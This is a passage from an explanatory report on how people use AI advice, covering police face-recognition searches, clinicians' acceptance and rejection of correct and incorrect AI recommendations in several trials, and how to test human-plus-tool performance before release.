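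White and colleagues suggest halving benchmark scores to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and its user. This rule is rough because the 90% came from mugshots and the 45% from passport photos. The rule is also based on software that is now more than ten years old. Better software would find more of the culprits, but it might also find closer lookalikes, so it wouldn't necessarily make the operator's job easier.

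According to Carragher and Hancock, the students found the applicant in about 45% of the lists that contained one and correctly rejected about 45% of the lists that did not. These rates can be applied to the worked example, where the culprit is on the list 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% in the experiment. In 1,000 searches, people this accurate would name about 214 culprits and at least 289 innocent people, so no more than 43% of the people they named would be guilty. That is far better than the 4.5% from a random draw, but a detective who arrested everyone they named would arrest more innocent people than guilty ones.

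### When people see the algorithm's answer

White's participants saw faces in random order and couldn't tell which one the software ranked highest. Carragher and Hancock showed people the software's answer. Their participants, recruited online in Britain, looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs without help. For another 84, some also saw an answer of "same" or "different" from a face recognition system they knew was simulated.

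The researchers had to invent the system's mistakes because the real algorithm behind it got all 168 pairs right. For most of these mistakes, they chose pairs that the algorithm had come closest to getting wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers in their first four experiments.

| System's accuracy | What participants saw or knew | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict; told the accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
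| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score; told the accuracy | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Verdict; told the accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Verdict; told it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Verdict; told the accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Verdict; told it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |

A good system made people more accurate, but never as accurate as the system itself. Neither seeing the similarity score nor knowing the system's accuracy made a statistically significant difference. The system that was barely better than chance did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even when they didn't know how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable.

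The first row gives a rough estimate of how often participants accepted the system's correct answers. To score 83.5% overall, they must have accepted 83% of those answers if they caught every one of the system's errors, or 86% if they caught none. Either way, they rejected about one correct answer in six or seven, although they knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time. At that rate, they would have been less accurate than the system even if they had caught all its errors.

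They also accepted wrong answers. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs was about 15 points lower than when people judged alone. That figure comes from only two pairs, but Carragher and Hancock's final experiment supports it. In that experiment, the system erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people get right unaided, and participants often left those errors uncorrected. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because most of these people could have judged the pairs correctly without the system's answer.

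These results are not enough to conclude that police should remove the human check. The test used pairs of faces, half of them genuine matches, while a police search may return hundreds of people who are all innocent. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier work in which averaging a person's judgment with an algorithm's gave better results than either alone. The person judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer first.

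### Scores and criminal records

Police facial recognition software often shows other information alongside the faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether this information changes how people judge the faces. They recruited 149 untrained adults online and showed them a real surveillance image of a robber next to three candidates. They randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

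Higher scores made the candidates look more like the robber to participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the candidate with a 98 at 4.21 for likeness, the one with a 90 at 3.58 and the one with an 84 at 3.20. But the scores did not change whom participants chose, although Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the highest score would attract the most picks. Of those who picked somebody, 34.5% picked the candidate with the 98, 31.8% the one with the 90 and 33.6% the one with the 84.

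A criminal record had more effect. In another task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the coast guard. The researchers again assigned these histories at random. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51.2% picked the candidate with the record of similar crimes. This result may matter more in practice than the one about scores, because police often search mugshot databases, where nearly every candidate has an arrest record.

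The two tasks can't be compared directly, because the one with scores used only white faces, the one with histories used only black faces, and most participants were white. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just seen. All three scores were high and appeared side by side, whereas the officer who arrested Robert Dillon apparently received one name with one score. An experiment with a single candidate might well produce a different result.

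The most worrying result is how often participants picked the wrong person, and it has little to do with either kind of bias. None of the candidates was the robber, and participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked someone in the task with scores and 57% did in the task with histories.

### Pictures too small to check

Merino and colleagues measured how small a face can get before people can no longer compare it. They showed 100 students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, half of which showed the same person twice. In each pair, they left one picture sharp and shrank the other until only 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it again. A US forensic science committee says in its guidance that face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels.

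| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy fell to the level of guessing at 10 pixels, but people were almost as certain as they had been at 30. Certainty is an average that counts a plain "yes" or "no" as 1, a "probably" as a half and "unsure" as zero. Merino and colleagues seem to have counted "unsure" as not correct, and they recorded "unsure" whenever someone ran out of time, so the figure of 35.9% does not mean that people did worse than a coin toss.

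At resolutions between 10 and 30 pixels, the algorithm was right at least 95% of the time on pairs that people could barely judge or couldn't judge at all. A detective's agreement with the software on such a picture is therefore almost no extra evidence that the match is correct, however confident the detective feels. The experiment also used evenly lit, front-facing mugshots, unlike many real probe images.

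### How far volunteers resemble police

The participants in the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, Stewart and Kukucka, and Merino and colleagues had no professional training. Nobody's liberty depended on their answers, and they could not look for other evidence. A detective with a real case might take more care. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that professional examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which fits with White's examiners making fewer wrong picks.

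But many operators aren't examiners. White's passport reviewers did no better than untrained people, so volunteers may be a fair substitute for staff who check faces as a small part of another job. Many police officers in the United States check faces this way. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff across seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

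The volunteers' results are a poorer guide to bias among experts. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how much biasing information sways forensic experts and novices. It found an equal effect on experienced crime scene investigators and students, but it used a mock crime scene, not faces. In a fingerprint experiment, researchers shuffled the software's list before giving it to professional examiners, who still declared more matches with whichever print was at the top. Face examiners could plausibly do the same, but White's study can't show whether they do, because its lists gave no rank or score.

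### Training, experience or natural ability

The evidence is weakest for short courses. Stewart and Kukucka cite 2019 research by Towler and colleagues, which found that training in face comparison had small and inconsistent benefits. White and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had yet tested whether the existing training guidelines worked, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy.

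Experience alone does not seem to improve accuracy. Passport staff who used the software checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day. The reviewers had between two months and 26 years of service, but length of service was unrelated to accuracy. One likely reason is that they rarely learned whether they had been right. In other experiments that White and colleagues cite, people got better at matching faces when they received feedback or made decisions in groups.

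The examiners had long training and specialist colleagues, and they were clearly better. Their training may not explain the difference, because there were only seven of them and their average could easily be off by 15 points. They may also have been good at faces to begin with. The passport office had no formal selection test, but White and colleagues point out that people who thought they were good at the work may have been the ones who stayed.

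People naturally differ enough in accuracy that selection alone could account for the examiners' whole advantage, though nothing shows that it does. Individual passport officers scored anywhere from 20% to 85%. If the reviewers' scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread that White and colleagues report (48.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points), the best quarter of them would average about 68% without further training, almost the same as the examiners.

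White and colleagues recommend choosing staff with a test of the actual task, which they expect to bring substantial gains at little cost. This seems to be the best-supported option for improving face matching itself, because earlier studies found that people who do well on one face test tend to do well on others. Carragher and Hancock's results also suggest that good matchers would still outperform others when using software, since how much the system helped people was not clearly related to their skill. However, none of these researchers selected staff by test and then measured their work, and a small police department may have few people to choose from.

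All this evidence concerns how well people compare faces. None of these experiments tested whether courses teach other habits, such as looking for corroboration, which people might learn without getting better at comparing faces.

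## What clinicians do with correct and incorrect AI advice

Medical trials have tested professionals, unlike most of the face-matching experiments. Researchers have given clinicians AI advice on written cases and images, sometimes with planted errors, and a network of clinics in Kenya has tried AI advice with real patients. Some of these clinicians had taken courses in using AI, so the trials also give some idea of the effect of training.

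### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, helped doctors diagnose. Fifty physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. A later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The physicians who could use GPT-4 gained little, if anything, from it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points).

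*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite problem. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the formula for combined accuracy to those 40 images.

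| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 70% of those images, so only the most experienced group was about as accurate as the advice. Experience made little difference when the advice was right, but it more than doubled the rate at which clinicians caught wrong advice. Few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the combined figures don't predict results in practice.

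The physicians in Goh's study had to decide when to consult GPT-4 and what to ask it, and they could easily ignore it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a rating beside every image. This may partly explain why the physicians used the advice too little and the radiologists used it too much.

### Newer trials: better than alone, worse than the tool

Later trials mostly find that AI helps clinicians, though clinicians using it still tend to do no better than AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial found that physicians with AI clearly beat AI alone. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached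 the same conclusion.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both the acceptance rate and the catch rate. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and judged whether each citation supported that answer before they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

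The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). When it was right, the physicians also ended up right 577 times (89.6%). When it was wrong, they ended up right in 31 of 92 decisions (33.7%). To match CORA's overall accuracy without accepting more of its correct advice, they would have needed to catch about 73% of its errors.

Wrong answers were much more persuasive when citations seemed to support them. Physicians who had been right at first gave up their answer in 15 of 23 of these cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the errors that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. The experiment also made every physician look at the citations, which a busy doctor may not do.

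As tools improve, rejecting correct advice becomes a bigger problem than accepting incorrect advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 82.2% of readings the pathologist confirmed a correct diagnosis, and in another 9.1% they changed a wrong one to a correct one. That leaves 460 readings, and the model's mistakes can account for at most 120 of them. In most of the others, the model probably gave the correct diagnosis and the pathologist did not use it.

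### Two trials of physicians trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in Pakistan with physicians who had taken AI training, one measuring the benefit of AI advice and the other the harm from wrong advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the benefit of access to a language model. Sixty physicians took part after training that specifically covered language models, and 58 finished. They had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

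The gain in Pakistan was much larger than the two points in Goh's trial, and the physicians' training in using AI may be one reason. Goh and colleagues chose physicians by specialty, not by whether they had learned to use AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* takes the recent trials to suggest that AI may help more when it comes with such training. But the unaided physicians in Pakistan also scored far lower than Goh's, so they had more room to improve. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between clinicians and the AI closed when the clinicians used it.

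| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% | about 13% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | about 71% |
| Benefit trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |

The trained physicians made much better use of the AI than Goh's physicians did. But Chanda's physicians closed just as much of the gap without writing any prompts, because CORA's answer appeared on the screen for every question. So part of what the course in Pakistan taught may have been how to get a good answer from a chatbot. If so, a developer could get some of the same benefit by displaying the answer automatically. The three trials used different cases and scoring, so the comparison in the table is only suggestive.

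*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which incorrect AI advice worsened physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

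The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 points across all six cases, three of which had planted errors in the advice. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group read it. Some physicians who avoided the errors may not have seen them, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

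The two results are compatible because the trials made different comparisons. The benefit trial compared the AI's ordinary advice with no AI, while the harm trial compared flawed AI advice with error-free AI advice. Physicians who got the flawed advice scored far higher than the unaided group in the benefit trial, which scored 42.6%. The trials involved different physicians and may have used different cases, so this doesn't prove that flawed advice is better than none. The harm trial doesn't show that it is worse either, because everyone in that trial had AI advice.

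In Chanda's data, correct advice from CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 73% to 90%, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy from 52% to 34%. If these rates held, CORA would have to be wrong about 47% of the time before the physicians did worse with it than without it. A tool that is usually right can therefore help on average and still lead doctors to harm patients they would have treated correctly on their own.

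Neither trial in Pakistan had an untrained group, so neither measured the effect of training. The harm trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice, as one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's review. The course may have reduced the damage, or it may have made physicians trust the AI more. Finding out would take a trial that randomly assigns physicians to a course or no course, gives both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice, and reports the acceptance rate and the catch rate separately.

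### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical education followed by a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends a patient's record, without identifying details, to an OpenAI model and returns advice. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get the advice.

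Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024. All the clinicians using the tool had received an orientation that included a warning that it could make mistakes. In 62% of the consultations, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 consultations, and at least part of it appeared in the final record in 67 of those (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

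The 58% probably overstates how readily clinicians adopted new errors, although the AI still failed to correct old ones. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgment and that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left those notes unchanged would seem to have followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually required a change. This difference could explain why clinicians appeared to prefer bad advice to good.

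Penda rebuilt the tool for 2025 so that it ran in the background and showed green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then carry on as before. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to use the tool.

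The rollout had two phases. In February, clinicians received initial training but no coaching. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit still gave a red result. The tool also ran for the comparison group without showing clinicians its alerts, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. Both groups began at 35–40%, which suggests that the alerts had little effect at first.

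Penda's managers had reviewed the alerts and considered most of them good, so from March they worked on how clinicians responded to them. A respected colleague at each clinic gave weekly coaching. Managers presented real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with others'. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine the alert was about.

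The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the visit records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | February, no coaching | March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
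| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that coaching works, and coaching probably did help. But Penda was also repairing the software in February. Responses had been slow, red alerts had not always been visible, and engineers were still adjusting what triggered them. No group used the repaired tool without coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of the repairs. Clinicians were also getting used to the tool, which may have contributed. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the improvements in diagnosis and treatment from one phase to the next could also be due to chance.

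The left-in-red rate also measures compliance, not judgment. A clinician who gives in to a mistaken red alert lowers the rate as much as one who heeds a correct one. The alerts were informative, since the physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment stayed red and in 34% of those that ended green. But one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Coaching people to clear alerts raises the acceptance rate and may lower the catch rate, which Penda did not report.

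Some of the gain may also have been in the notes rather than in the care, because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and the physicians judged quality from the notes alone. In follow-up calls, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

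A second trial began four days after the first rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham lists the Gates Foundation as the funder. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

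An expert panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records as better. So AI Consult seems to improve what clinicians write down and decide, but nobody has shown that it helps patients recover better. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because it was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier rollout and kept what they had learned.

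This time Penda added no incentives to use the tool. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, clinicians followed at least some of the advice in 484 other cases where the panel did not consider their response justified, so getting them to notice an alert solves only part of the problem.

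Not every trial in live care has found that AI changes what doctors do. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether specialists had copied the assessments of a chatbot that interviewed patients beforehand. The notes of doctors who received its reports were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This rules out wholesale copying, but the comparison would not reveal a few copied errors.

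### Unaided skill after AI becomes routine

Operators may also get worse at working without the tool. During colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as they search. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points.

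*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

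The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioning that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

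A heavier workload is one possible explanation. The study included 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. If the same doctors were doing that many more examinations, they may have been more tired or hurried. They found just as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous ones, though advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

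van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, object to the word "deskilling". They call the change "skill reallocation": doctors practise a task less once a machine does it reliably, and attend to other things. In their view this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills that it needs when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. These would be sensible whatever caused the fall in Poland.

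In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They also pointed out that if AI weakens unaided skill, the trials that favour it may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have got worse. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers some evidence against such a loss of skill, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls it a reassuring signal.

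Penda's clinicians also seemed to learn from AI Consult. The share of visits in which the first check gave a red result fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. One possible reason is that AI Consult commented after clinicians had recorded their own view, whereas the colonoscopy software highlights growths while the doctor is still looking. But nobody switched AI Consult off to test what clinicians had retained, and part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

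### Three deficits that need different remedies

When clinicians follow wrong AI advice, often they may not have known the right answer in the first place. In Chanda's study, physicians failed to catch 61 of CORA's wrong answers. In 44 of those cases, they were already wrong before they saw the advice, and in the other 17 they abandoned a correct answer. A course on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, could have helped directly with the 17. For most of the 44, the physicians needed to know more dermatology or to look the answer up.

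Clinicians with weak clinical knowledge need teaching, supervision or a senior colleague to ask. Their weak knowledge also makes it hard to decide whether they should have the tool. The physicians in Pakistan had low unaided scores and gained a great deal from AI, while Dratsch's least experienced radiologists were the worst at catching its errors. The clinicians who gain most from good advice can therefore be the most exposed to bad advice. Withholding the tool would protect them from its mistakes, but it could prevent more correct diagnoses than it saved.

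Other clinicians know the medicine but not the tool. The first version of AI Consult misread the abbreviation "FGC", which its users wrote for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Clinicians who have seen a few such mistakes can recognise the next one, so short, specific training suits this gap well. Developers can supply much of the material because they can collect a model's typical mistakes from many customers. The training also has to cover the tool's strengths. Clinicians at Penda said they lost confidence in AI Consult when its advice didn't fit local conditions, and the researchers think this is why they ignored much of its good advice.

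Lack of time affects even clinicians who know both the medicine and the tool. In Korom's study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many checks. Penda sees about 1,000 patients a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about 57 hours of clinicians' time each day. In the later randomised trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool, so clinicians handled the alerts in almost no additional time. This may be one reason they so often followed only part of the advice.

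No course can supply those hours, so the deployer has to add staff, see fewer patients or accept fewer alerts. To find out what its clinicians lack, a deployer could test them on the same kinds of cases in three ways: without AI, with AI at normal speed, and with AI and no time limit. Clinicians who fail without AI need more clinical knowledge. Those who do well alone but follow wrong advice at normal speed may only need more time. If they still follow it with no time limit, they probably need to learn more about the tool.

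## Testing people with the tool before release

Developers can rarely see what operators do with a tool after selling it, but they can watch people use it before release. Researchers running such a test know the right answer to every case, so they can measure the acceptance rate and the catch rate directly. The main difficulty is making the test similar enough to real work.

### Planning a test

Suppose a company wants to sell face search software to police departments. It could plan its test in seven steps.

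1. Name the intended operators, including the least trained people likely to act on the output. For face search, these include detectives who never run a search and only receive a name and a photo from another department, as in Fargo.
2. List the tasks where an error does harm. Here the operator has to reject a candidate list that doesn't contain the culprit, notice an unsuitable probe image, and find corroboration before asking for a warrant.
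3. Recruit people like those operators. The company may need its customers' help, because it can't easily find working detectives by itself.
4. Give participants only the training that operators will really get. If most officers will receive a two-page guide, a day with an instructor would make the test useless.
5. Include seeded cases, which are cases with known answers, and make the tool's output wrong in some of them. The tool's own past mistakes are better material than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Participants also need correct outputs, or someone who rejects everything would get a perfect catch rate.
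6. Compare the results with current practice. A second group works on the same cases with whatever detectives use now.
7. Set the pass mark before seeing any results. One option is the break-even catch rate, which is 45% for a 90% accurate tool whose operators accept 95% of its correct outputs. A company that considers a wrongful arrest much worse than a missed suspect might set a separate, stricter limit on false matches.

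Participants should not know in advance which outputs are wrong, and ideally should not know that any are. Chanda and colleagues told physicians they were evaluating a decision-support tool but did not tell them that some of its answers and citations were incorrect.

Users' opinions of the tool are a poor criterion for deciding whether it passes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

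### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested medical chatbots in this way in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The operators were members of the public, who in real life would also be the patients.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed where the right course of action fell on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

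The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

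| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which means it named one in no more than about 48% of cases. So chatbots made people worse at identifying what might explain their symptoms, but had no measurable effect on how well they decided where to seek help, which matters more for their safety.

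The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a longer list had more chances of being correct, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Comparing users with the control group is fairer because people in both groups answered the same two questions.

Without the control group, the researchers would have known that participants did worse than the model, as clinicians often do, but not that the participants would have done better with a search engine. The participants don't seem to have noticed this, since those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

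### Where the right answers got lost

The transcripts show that relevant conditions were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in 66–73%, depending on the model, when they had only the users' messages. Users then left the condition out of their final answer in at least half of the cases where one had come up. The second loss was larger, at least 34 percentage points compared with about 26 for the first.

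Much of the first loss occurred because users left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

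In the best-known example, two people described the same symptoms to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, it told the other to rest in a dark, quiet room, which could kill a real patient. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told the magazine that nobody knows why such small changes of wording alter the advice so much. A plausible explanation in this case is that only the first person said the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed and something a doctor would have asked about.

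The second loss occurred because the models mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones. They offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said that it "seemed pretty confident".

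Some users did better. One noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and redirected the conversation. Another withheld some symptoms and used them later to check the model's suggestions, a sensible test that can also make the advice worse.

A developer who had seen only the final scores wouldn't have known which loss to work on, so recording the conversations is worth the trouble even in a small test.

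### Why exam questions did not predict the result

Medical benchmarks often use questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on 236 such questions, covering the conditions in their scenarios, with the results of people using those models, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

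An exam question leaves out both of the steps that failed. Its writer has already selected the relevant symptoms and put them in medical language, and nobody has to pick the right suggestion out of a conversation afterwards. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first omission the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

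### Why simulated users did not predict it either

Having a second language model play the user is a cheaper way to test conversations. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

The simulation didn't identify which scenarios were hard for real users. For naming conditions, how well simulated users did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real users did on it, so a developer couldn't correct for the simulated users' better performance by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users also varied much less than real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

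GPT-4o may just have been bad at simulating people, but a much larger comparison had a similar result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop on 165 tasks, with an AI agent handling their requests. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

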